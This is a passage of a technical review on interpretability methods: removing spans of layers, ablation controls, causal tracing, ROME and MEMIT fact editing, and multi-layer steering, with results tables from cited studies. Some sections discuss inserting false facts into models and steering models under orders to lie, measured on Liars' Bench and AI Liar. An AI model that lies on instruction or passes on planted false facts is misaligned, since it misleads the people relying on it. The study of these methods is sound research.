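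A search can also find a good set of layers to remove with few tests, even when the effects are not additive. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *EvoPress*, evaluated all 8,008 ways to remove six pairs of adjacent layers from Llama-3-8B. Their evolutionary search, which repeatedly swaps a removed pair for a kept one and retains improvements, found the best set after testing only 56 models. Effects in the same model were clearly not additive, since one set of removals gave a perplexity of 188.0 and removing further parts as well lowered it to 24.4. Sieberling and colleagues say the search was easy because small changes to the set usually cause small changes in performance.

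Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, avoid testing shortened models during the search. They multiply each layer's output by a factor that is 1 in the intact model and calculate how the loss on each text responds to a small change in that factor. If $a_{si}$ is the response for text $s$ and layer $i$, the predicted damage from removing a set $S$ is proportional to

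$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_{si}\Big)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of texts. Expanding the square gives a term for every pair of layers, which is positive if the two tend to push the loss in the same direction on the same texts. The total can't be negative, so this method cannot predict an improvement from removing several critical layers, as the earlier pairwise method did. Its weakness is that the response to a slight weakening of a layer may differ from the response to its removal.

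With 8 of 32 layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 63.1% on MMLU, slightly below the 65.4% of a one-shot cosine score. With 40 of 80 layers removed from Llama-3.3-70B, it did almost 23 points better than the other methods; here the cosine score had picked a single block of consecutive layers. The prediction could identify strong candidates but not rank them exactly. In one case, after brief retraining, the set that Jansen and colleagues' formula ranked first did worse on several tests than a set it ranked below more than a dozen others.

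## What removing a span of layers shows

An engineer who cuts a span of layers from a model only needs to know how well the shortened model works. Researchers also remove spans, or block part of what happens in them, to find out which layers of the intact model produce a behaviour. People can mistake a large drop for evidence of four different claims, each of which needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment |
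|---|---|
| The model needs the span for the behaviour | Alter the whole span in one run |
| The model needs each layer in the span | Alter each layer alone, with the others intact |
| The layers in the span interact | Compare the joint effect with the sum of the single-layer effects |
| The span is specific to the behaviour | Measure other behaviours after the same alteration, and the same behaviour after altering comparable parts of the network |

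A large joint effect supports only the claim that the model needs the span. Suppose removing layers 10 to 13 lowers a logit difference by 2. The drop would be the same whether layer 12 was responsible for all of it, each layer contributed 0.5, any one of the four layers would have been enough to prevent it, or the removal disrupted the model more generally.

A span can also have a larger effect than any of its layers without any interaction between them. If four layers each contribute 0.5 and their effects simply add, removing all four has four times the effect of removing one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared joint and summed effects for factual recall. They patched the MLPs of several adjacent layers at once, and also added up the effects of patching each one alone. The highest joint effect was typically at least 20%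 above the highest sum. At 20% above, the sum is 83% of the joint effect, so most of the span's advantage over a single layer comes from adding the layers' separate effects. The 20% is only a rough measure of interaction, because the two maxima may come from different spans.

### The name shortcut in Laya

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 28-layer model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. The model computes each option's score from the stream at a marker token placed before the option. To test whether the model follows names or descriptions, they moved every name onto another option's description. Their fine-tuned version of Laya then picked the option with the originally correct name on 66.9% of 320 questions. They call this the name shortcut.

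Blocking each marker's attention to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17, without removing any layers, cut the shortcut rate by 50.7 points to 16.2%. Accuracy on the unaltered questions stayed at 90%. The shortcut therefore depends on markers attending to those names somewhere in these layers.

When layers were blocked one at a time, layer 16 had the largest effect, at 41.2 points. Layers 13, 17 and 20 each had an effect of at least five points, and all other layers had less. Because no single layer had as large an effect as the whole window, Khan and colleagues conclude that several layers read the name redundantly and that each contributes part of the effect.

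These numbers don't show whether the layers are redundant or their effects add up. If the effects add up, layers 14, 15 and 17 must together contribute 9.5 points. This fits the reported ranges if, for example, layers 14 and 15 contribute 2 points each and layer 17 contributes 5.5. If the layers can replace one another, the joint effect should exceed the sum. But layers 16 and 17 alone account for at least 46.2 points, so the excess is at most 4.5 points, unless blocking only layer 14 or only layer 15 made the shortcut more common. If layer 17 has a large effect, the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

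Removing layer 16 alone also produces 81% of the effect of removing the whole window, which would be surprising if the neighbouring layers could compensate for its removal. The layers may still overlap somewhat in function, but the comparison with the window does not show this.

Like accuracy, the shortcut rate records only which option scores highest, not by how much. In the median question, the option with the originally correct name led by 12.2 logits before the four-layer block was changed and trailed by 22.4 afterward. Single-layer effects in logits would allow a better test of whether those effects add up to the joint effect, but Khan and colleagues report them as rates.

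The result also applies only to one kind of connection, not to whole layers. When the researchers replaced the output of every attention head in a layer with its average, the shortcut rate fell by at least five points in layers 0, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 15, but not in layer 16. In layer 16, markers take information from both names and descriptions, which support competing answers. Removing all of the layer's attention probably removes evidence for both answers, so the balance between them changes little.

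### Moving and lengthening the span

The choice of layers 14 to 17 is partly arbitrary. Khan and colleagues moved the four-layer window through the network two layers at a time, which gives these drops in the shortcut rate:

| Layers with blocked connections | Drop in points |
|---|---|
| 12–15 | 10 |
| 14–17 | 51 |
| 16–19 | 52 |
| 18–21 | 15 |
| All 28 | 63 |

The two windows that contain layers 16 and 17 have almost the same effect, and the other windows have much smaller effects. The large effect for layers 14 to 17 is therefore weak evidence that layers 14 and 15 matter. Blocking only layers 16 and 17 would test this directly.

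Blocking a longer window suggests that the effects of neighbouring windows are sub-additive, the opposite of what redundancy predicts. If the effects of layers 12–15 and 16–19 added up, blocking all eight layers should leave a shortcut rate of about 5%. On the full set of 951 questions, it left 12.8%, even though the rate before blocking was lower there, at 58.8%. Blocking only layers 14–17 left 14.5%. The evidence is weak because the two question sets differ and some of the shortcut survives even when all 28 layers are blocked.

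Moving the window also guards against choosing the wrong span. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the markers would read names in the first third of the network, but blocking windows in layers 0 to 7 changed the rate by at most 0.6 points.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses windows of two and four layers in the same way, but with patching instead of blocking. It treats a larger effect for a wider window as accumulated recovery, which does not imply that every layer in the window does the same thing. A result at one length may not carry over to another. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) removes two separate spans from image models and finds that their effects are roughly additive until the early span is long enough to change the effect of the later one.

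### Restoring one layer at a time

Another follow-up is to remove the whole span and then put back one layer. The resulting drop in damage is that layer's conditional score, meaning its effect when the rest of the span is already missing. This score equals the single-layer effect if all effects add, is larger if the layers can replace one another, and is smaller if they depend on one another.

For Laya, the test would start with the connections blocked in layers 14 to 17, which gives a shortcut rate of 16.2%. If the layers' effects add, unblocking layer 16 should raise the rate by 41.2 points to 57.4%. If the other layers can replace layer 16, unblocking one of them should restore much of the shortcut. If layer 16 depends on information the markers receive in layers 14 and 15, unblocking it alone should raise the rate by less than 41.2 points.

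Khan and colleagues did not run this test, but they did a related one. They took the stream at the markers from a run with the original names and copied it into the run with the moved names. They then measured how far the correct option's lead recovered:

| Copied after layer | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets of options used to select components | 4% | 33% | 41% | 90% | 95% |
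| Two other sets of options | 3% | 10% | 14% | 70% | 88% |

Each copy includes everything the markers have read so far, so only the increases give information about particular layers. The increase at layer 16 is by far the largest, while layers 14 and 15 together add only 4 to 8 points. This agrees with the single-layer blocks and suggests that the reading is concentrated in a few layers rather than spread evenly over the window.

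An experimenter can restore a removed layer either by running it again on whatever input the damaged network provides or by inserting its saved output from the intact run. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses saved outputs to restore single connections while the other removed connections stay ablated. A saved output also reflects what earlier layers computed. Suppose layer 10 detects which name occurs twice, and layer 11 uses this to write the answer. With both layers removed, running layer 11 again doesn't restore the answer, but inserting its saved output does. The second result alone would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need layer 10. Comparing the two results shows that layer 11 depends on layer 10.

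Experiments that restore a direction need random controls as much as those that remove one. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), an ablation at layer 5 impaired a model's spatial reasoning, and adding back a chosen direction at layer 6 recovered 8.0 percentage points. Random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation as large as that average. Much of the recovery may therefore come from returning the residual stream to a more normal size, regardless of the direction added.

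### Matching by layer and matching by size

A span of layers is specific to a behaviour only if altering other parts of the network harms that behaviour less. In Laya, the researchers also blocked the markers' attention to the question, to the text and to the other options. None of these changed the shortcut rate by more than 5.9 points in any four-layer window. These controls are fairly strong because the markers put 27.4% of their attention on the question in the middle layers, compared with 12.3% on their own names in the six layers where that share was highest.

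When the tested set is large, different ways of matching can give very different controls. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* divides attention heads into communities according to which heads' weights fit together. It then ablates the community that contains most of the induction heads. To measure copying, it gives the model a block of random tokens followed by the same block again, and calculates how much lower the loss is on the repetition. The table shows how much of this advantage disappeared, with medians of five random sets for each control:

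| Model | Heads in the community | Community | Control matched by layer | Control matched by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

A layer-matched control contains as many heads from each layer as the community does, while a size-matched control contains the same total number of heads, drawn from anywhere outside the community. The choice of control makes no difference in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia-2.8B the community seems to be special when compared with one control and not when compared with the other.

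This community holds more than half of the heads in 17 layers, which leaves too few others for the control matched by layer. That control therefore has to include 222 of the community's own heads, and its 90.5% result may reflect their loss. The control matched by size avoids this overlap but takes more of its heads from other layers. Its 2.9% result therefore can't rule out that removing almost any large set of heads from the community's layers would stop the copying. A fairer test would remove part of the community and an equal number of other heads from each layer.

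The depth of the removed heads can matter even when none of them belong to the community. In Pythia-160M, removing random non-community heads from the community's layers did about four times as much damage as removing random non-community heads from anywhere in the model. The GPT-Neo results support no conclusion, because removing random sets of heads did almost as much damage as removing the community.

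When a span of whole layers is removed, no components remain in those layers to serve as a matched control. The experimenter can instead remove spans of the same length at other depths, or add random disturbances of the same size in the same layers. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026), a study of neurons in image models, matches its controls by both layer and size of output, and six such control sets had almost no effect.

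The head communities also show that interaction depends on how one divides the set. In GPT-2 small, ablating the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the copying advantage, and ablating the other 25 heads destroyed 72.9%. These effects are sub-additive because they sum to 133.7%, whereas ablating the whole community destroyed 94.7%.

But one of the 25 heads attends to the previous token. Ablating it alone destroyed 1.9%, and ablating the other 24 destroyed 13.5%. Divided into three this way, the community is super-additive, because its parts add up to only 76.2%. The previous-token head and the other 24 strongly compensate for each other's loss, while their effects overlap with those of the induction heads in a different way, perhaps because they carry out successive steps of the same computation. Comparing a whole span only with the sum of its layers can likewise hide interactions of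 opposite sign.

### Effects on other behaviours

Testing specificity also requires measuring what else the alteration damages. In GPT-2 small, ablating the community raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.21 to 11.76 nats. It hardly changed the loss on the first block and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the damage was mostly, but not entirely, to copying. In GPT-2 large, the loss on ordinary text rose by 4.8 nats, so the corresponding community was clearly not specific to copying.

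The intact model must do well enough on the comparison task for its score to fall. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a copying task with arithmetic in GPT-2 small. The intact model scored 0.0% on the arithmetic, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Ablating the selected heads seemed to affect copying more than arithmetic, but the difference was hard to distinguish from the difference for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repetition).

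A comparison task can have redundancy of its own, which can hide the effect of a block. In Laya's unaltered questions, the name and description support the same answer, so the model can do without the name, and the four-layer block hardly changed accuracy. When the researchers deleted the descriptions, the same block lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%. The window therefore serves the ordinary, correct use of names as well as the shortcut.

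### How the task and further training change the result

Removing a span of layers can barely affect performance on one task while lowering it on another. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed blocks of increasing length from seven language models. For each length, they chose the block whose input and output were most similar in direction, then briefly trained the shortened model on web text. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat until they had removed about half of the layers in Llama-2 models, or a fifth in Qwen models, and then fell to chance level. But in Llama-2-70B, removing any number of layers lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

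Healing, the brief training after layers are removed, also changed the result. Gromov and colleagues tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without comparing any activations. Before healing, this quickly reduced Llama-2-70B to near guessing on question-answering tests. After healing, the model did about as well as one shortened with the similarity method. Testing before healing shows whether the intact model relies on the span, while testing after healing shows whether the remaining layers can be trained to work without it. Gromov and colleagues infer that healing mainly repairs the mismatch where the layers were removed. That is plausible after so little training, but good performance after healing does not show that the original model made no use of those layers.

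Later work has found clearer limits to recovery. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers and trained the shortened models on answers written by the intact ones. A shortened Llama model kept about 91% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write out an answer. They also retrained all the weights of three shortened models on GSM8K's own training problems:

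| Model | Intact | Shortened | Shortened and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not stated | 11.3% |

Performance collapsed before retraining, so the models depended on the removed layers. Because retraining partly restored it, much of the ability does not require those particular layers, though the other layers may have had to relearn it. The remaining gap may be due to the missing layers or to too little training, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

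Further training does not always change which layers matter. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. Removing any one of the most important layers (layer 23 in Qwen, layers 15 and 18 in Llama) reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 60 to 80%. The same layers were the most important in the original models and in versions with three kinds of later training. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10 to 30%.

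Nepal and colleagues did not remove several layers together, so the weaker effects on TriviaQA don't show that factual recall could survive the loss of a whole span. The large effects on mathematics don't show that the critical layers are specific to reasoning, because these layers may do arithmetic on which written reasoning depends. In one example, Qwen without layer 23 set up a word problem correctly but calculated 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing single middle layers from Llama also made it worse at simple sums, which they scored only on the first token of the answer.

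A small effect after further training can also make a span of layers seem irrelevant when it is not. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on questions with shuffled names, which taught it to rely on descriptions. Its shortcut rate, the share of altered questions on which it followed the name, was only 11.2%, and blocking the name connections in layers 14 to 17 lowered this to 4.7%. However, blocking the description connections in the same layers raised the rate to 55.9%, which shows that the model was still using the names but the descriptions had outweighed them.

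### Is the damaged model still the same model?

One objection to removing many layers is that the result is no longer the model being explained. The layer after the gap receives an input unlike any in its training, and its response may be weak evidence about the intact network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that three common interventions produce activations outside the normal range, even when the model's behaviour still looks right. Larger interventions do not always do more damage, since replacing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less harm than replacing 26 of them.

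The objection doesn't matter to an engineer, who wants to use the shortened model itself. Researchers can reply that every causal experiment compares the intact network with an altered one. The altered network can be unnatural, as long as the lost behaviour results from the missing computation and not from a general breakdown.

Other measurements can help tell these apart. In GPT-2 small, the first-block loss stayed normal while copying collapsed, which a general breakdown would not easily explain. If restoring one layer of a removed span brings the behaviour back, the rest of the network must still work well enough to use that layer's output. Replacing layers with their average outputs keeps the stream closer to normal, and the interaction Su and colleagues found between neighbouring layers was still present with this replacement.

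If removing a span of layers reduces the model to guessing on every task, there is no selective damage left to measure. The model will also fail the tested behaviour whether or not the removed layers had anything to do with it. In that case, removing the shortest span that has a clear effect, or blocking a single kind of connection as in Laya, gives better evidence than removing a longer span with a larger effect.

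## Editing several layers at once

Researchers also change layers to control a model, for example to make it stop lying on request or answer that the Space Needle is in Paris. Ablation only removes something from the network, while an edit can also add something new, so a layer that hardly matters under ablation can be a good place for an edit. A layer where an edit does nothing alone can still contribute when several layers are edited together.

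### How edits differ from ablation

Steering adds a vector to the stream while the model runs,

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a direction linked to a behaviour and $\alpha$ is the strength. To find $v$, researchers often run the model on two sets of prompts, such as orders to lie and orders to tell the truth, and subtract the average streams.

Ablating a layer causes a change whose size depends on what the layer writes, whereas in steering the experimenter chooses the size. A layer that writes nothing relevant scores zero under ablation, but a steering vector added there still reaches every later layer.

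Another kind of edit removes a direction from the stream after some layer. This deletes everything the earlier layers wrote along that direction, but later layers can write it again. Weight edits change what a layer computes and can make it write something it never wrote before.

### A feature with two sources

In a hypothetical network, the residual stream contains 1.0 unit of some feature after layer 10. Layers 11 to 14 each add 0.25, whatever the stream contains, so the total reaches 2.0. A readout after layer 14 measures the amount of the feature, up to a maximum of 1.0.

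| Edit | Amount after layer 14 | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Remove the feature from the stream after layer 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remove what layers 11 to 14 add | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remove it after layer 10, and remove what layer 14 adds | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Remove it after layer 10, and remove what layers 11 to 14 add | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the feature from the stream after layer 14 | 0 | 0 |

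Removing either source alone doesn't change the readout, but removing both lowers it to 0. Layer 14 therefore seems useless to edit while the feature is still in the stream after layer 10. Once the feature is removed there, removing what layer 14 adds lowers the readout by 0.25.

Layers 11 to 14 write the same amount in every case, so no self-repair occurs here. The interaction comes entirely from the saturated readout, because the effects on the amount of the feature add exactly.

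Layer 14 wrote only an eighth of the feature, but the last edit in the table still succeeds at that single layer because the residual stream also carries what earlier layers wrote.

### Causal tracing with windows of layers

The best-known attempt to choose a layer for editing by first locating a behaviour is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which studied factual recall. They ran the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in. Adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored some of the activations from the run without noise and measured how much of the probability returned. This method, called causal tracing, is a form of activation patching.

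Restoring the whole stream at the last token of the subject's name, after layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues concluded that the information builds up over several layers and restored ten consecutive MLPs at once. The best window, layers 13 to 22, raised the probability by 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

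Each window's result is plotted at a layer near its middle, so a reader can easily mistake the 6.6 points for the effect of layer 17 alone. The single-layer effects could be weak even if the layers don't interact, since ten effects of 0.66 points would add up to 6.6.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact. To test this, they developed ROME (rank-one model editing), which writes a new fact into one MLP. An MLP ends with a matrix $W$ that turns a vector of internal activations, the key, into the MLP's output. ROME averages the key $k_*$ for the subject's name over several contexts. It then uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix to

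$$\hat W = W + \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,$$

where $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the subject's name now produces the new output. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the change small for other common keys.

In a test of 10,000 facts, edited one at a time with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 22.2% of the time before the edit and 99.8% after it. Editing one MLP is therefore enough to change the answer, although restoring one MLP has almost no effect. Restoring an MLP can only bring back its output from the clean run, whereas ROME searches for an output strong enough to change the answer without edits to other layers.

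### Spreading an edit over several layers

A successor, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to edit the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They chose these layers by causal tracing. They spread the edit over all six because earlier work suggested that smaller weight changes are more robust.

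For each fact, MEMIT first finds the stream $z$ after the last edited layer, $L$, that would give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order. Layer $\ell$ has to supply

$$\frac{z - h_L}{L - \ell + 1},$$

where $h_L$ is the stream that the partly edited model currently produces after layer $L$. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all of the rest. If every layer supplied exactly its share and no other layer reacted, each would contribute a sixth of the total. In practice each edit changes the input of the later layers, so MEMIT recomputes the activations before every step.

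After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME. ROME inserted the facts one after another, each edit disturbing the previous ones, while MEMIT fitted them all together, so this gap doesn't measure the benefit of editing six layers. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.4%, which shows that a single layer can store all these facts, but the resulting model's text was badly repetitive and its answers about similar subjects often changed.

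A fairer test used MEMIT throughout and varied the layers it edited. Editing more of the layers that causal tracing had identified made the new facts more reliable and did less harm to other facts, while editing late layers worked considerably worse. All versions divided one target change among their layers, so adding a layer did not simply make the edit stronger.

Researchers still choose layers this way. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats causal tracing with ten-layer windows on Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10, but it also directly compares MEMIT on eight candidate layer ranges.

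### Tracing scores and the best layer to edit

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best where the tracing effect for that fact is largest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact, they traced windows of five MLPs and recorded the share of the lost probability that each window restored. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

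At layer 6 (counting from 1), which ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside the layers that MEMIT edits, but ROME could still change them.

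Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably comes mainly from the difference between the last layer and the rest.

Further experiments suggest that the ceiling doesn't explain the whole result. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, replacing it with the answer from the noised run, and forcing the right answer when the subject's name was noised. They used four editing methods, two of which changed five layers and so could match the traced window exactly. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained between 21% and 93% of the variation, which often left plenty unexplained. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. It helped most in the task with noised names, which is the most similar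 to causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override the output of other layers, so many layers may be able to store a fact even if only some actually do. They also question this explanation, because layers are not interchangeable. This objection is weaker for layers that are close together, since Lad and colleagues found that swapping adjacent layers usually does limited damage.

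Averaged over many facts, causal tracing pointed to early and middle MLPs, which are better places to edit than the last layers. For an individual fact, though, the tracing effect gives almost no further help in choosing which layer to edit. This result does not show that causal tracing is wrong about where information flows.

Other measurements may be more useful for other kinds of edits. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measures how closely the difference vectors from individual pairs of prompts agree in direction at each layer. Steering worked well more often at layers with high agreement. This finding is about steering towards a concept, so it doesn't conflict with the result about facts.

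### Steering one layer or several

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, compared single-layer and multi-layer steering on models under orders to lie. They counted an answer as honest if it agreed with what the unaltered model said when asked plainly. The table gives the percentage of honest answers on two benchmarks:

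| Model | Liars' Bench, one layer | Liars' Bench, several | AI Liar, one layer | AI Liar, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 91.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 76.0 | 86.6 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Falcon3-3B | 84.0 | 88.5 | 71.8 | 75.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 54.2 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| Average | 78.3 | 80.7 | 74.5 | 73.9 |

The averages are nearly equal, but the results for individual models differ more, in both directions. Steering several layers helped Phi and Falcon on both benchmarks and slightly hurt Qwen on both. Llama lost on the first benchmark and gained on the second, AI Liar, while OLMo did the opposite. The AI Liar average fell only because OLMo lost 14.6 points, as the other four models gained 3.0 points on average.

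Many of these differences may be noise. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the comparison of one layer with several, but their intervals for similar comparisons are about plus or minus three to six points for each model.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) compared ways of steering models towards styles such as bullet points and archaic language. They steered a single layer with every method because older methods make the output worse when applied to too many layers at once.

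Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the steering across layers in a bell curve, strongest at a central layer. In six of seven models, this gave more honest answers than steering the best single layer they found. The exception was a Mistral model, which scored 40.7% with one layer and 32.9% with the bell curve.

A weight edit can show more directly how much each part of the network contributes. The main method of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues rescales selected weights throughout the network. When they restricted this edit to layer 13 of Llama, it kept 46% of its benefit on Liars' Bench. In Phi, editing only the first 26 of 32 layers gave 123% of the benefit of editing all of them, so the edits in the last six layers made the result worse. The success of a multi-layer edit therefore doesn't show that editing each layer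 helped.

### Matching strength and tuning

Suppose an experimenter subtracts 0.4 units of the feature from the stream at one layer of the hypothetical network. This leaves 1.6 units, and the readout stays at 1.0. Repeating the subtraction after each of layers 10 to 14 removes all 2.0 units, and the readout falls to 0. Subtracting 2.0 units after layer 10 alone has the same result, so the difference comes from the total subtracted rather than the number of layers edited.

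Published comparisons often don't show whether steering many layers works better than steering one at the same total strength. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured strength relative to the typical length of the stream at each layer. Their single-layer strengths normally ranged from 0.18 to 1. When they steered all 32 layers of Llama, they used strengths from 0.01 to 0.1 per layer, which add up to between 0.32 and 3.2. Góral and colleagues kept the total equal when they compared the bell curve with other ways of spreading strength across layers, and the bell curve worked best. But they tuned the single-layer strength separately, so this test supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show that steering many layers is better than steering one.

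Defining an equal total is harder than it seems, because vectors at different layers can reinforce one another. If $K$ vectors of length 1 have an average cosine similarity $c$ and the experimenter scales each by $\alpha$, their sum has length

$$\alpha\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\,c}.$$

Scaling the $K$ vectors by $1/\sqrt K$ keeps the length of their sum at 1 if they are perpendicular ($c = 0$). If they are parallel ($c = 1$), the factor should be $1/K$. This calculation is approximate, because the layers in between transform each vector before the next one is added.

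Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, show how much the scaling matters. They steered Llama-3-8B towards the yes-or-no answers that fit six personality traits. In the layers where steering worked best, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.65, which gives the combined lengths in this table. The last column is the average change in the probability of the intended answer:

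| Layers steered | Strength at each | Approximate combined length | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 1 | 1 | +7.8 |
| Best four | 1 | 3.4 | −4.0 |
| Best four | 1/2 | 1.7 | +10.1 |

Editing the four best layers, meaning those with the largest average single effects, looks harmful at full strength and helpful at half strength. It raised the perplexity of the model's explanations by 143 at full strength and by 3 at half strength. At half strength, editing all four beats editing one by only 2.3 points, and the combined vector is still 1.7 times as long as the single-layer vector, so the extra strength might explain the advantage.

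Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested all 4,960 sets of three layers in two models. The three layers with the largest single effects formed the best fixed set in only 10 of 24 settings. However, the interactions between pairs were only about a hundredth the size of the single effects. At full strength, on inputs where the model was not already almost certain of the intended answer, choosing layers by their single effects lost at most 4.8 points. When they chose the best three layers for each input, a third of the sets for Llama included a layer where steering did practically nothing. Such a layer added 0.02 points to the effect of the other two, compared with 8.0 for an active third layer.

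Tuning effort matters for a similar reason. If 15 settings are equally good and each validation score has a standard error of 3 points, the best score will be about 5 points too high by chance. A separate test set removes this bias, but a longer search can also find a setting that is truly better. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues allowed 15 settings for each kind of steering and chose among them on validation data. For OLMo, they also tried weaker single-layer strengths and chose one of these. The extra tuning may have contributed to the large advantage of single-layer steering on AI Liar for that model.

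The opposite bias arises when the single-layer method is tested at only one fixed layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* reports that the best layer depends strongly on the concept, so such a test can make steering look unreliable when it would work well at another layer. Steering every layer avoids a bad choice of layer, and can outperform single-layer steering for that reason alone.

An experimenter can also match edits by how much they harm the model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues rejected any setting that raised perplexity by 15% or more, whether it steered one layer or many. This limit avoids the problem of adding up vectors from different layers, but two edits below it can still do different amounts of harm. Experimenters learn more by varying the strength of each edit and comparing the benefits at the same perplexity, with random directions of the same strength as a control.
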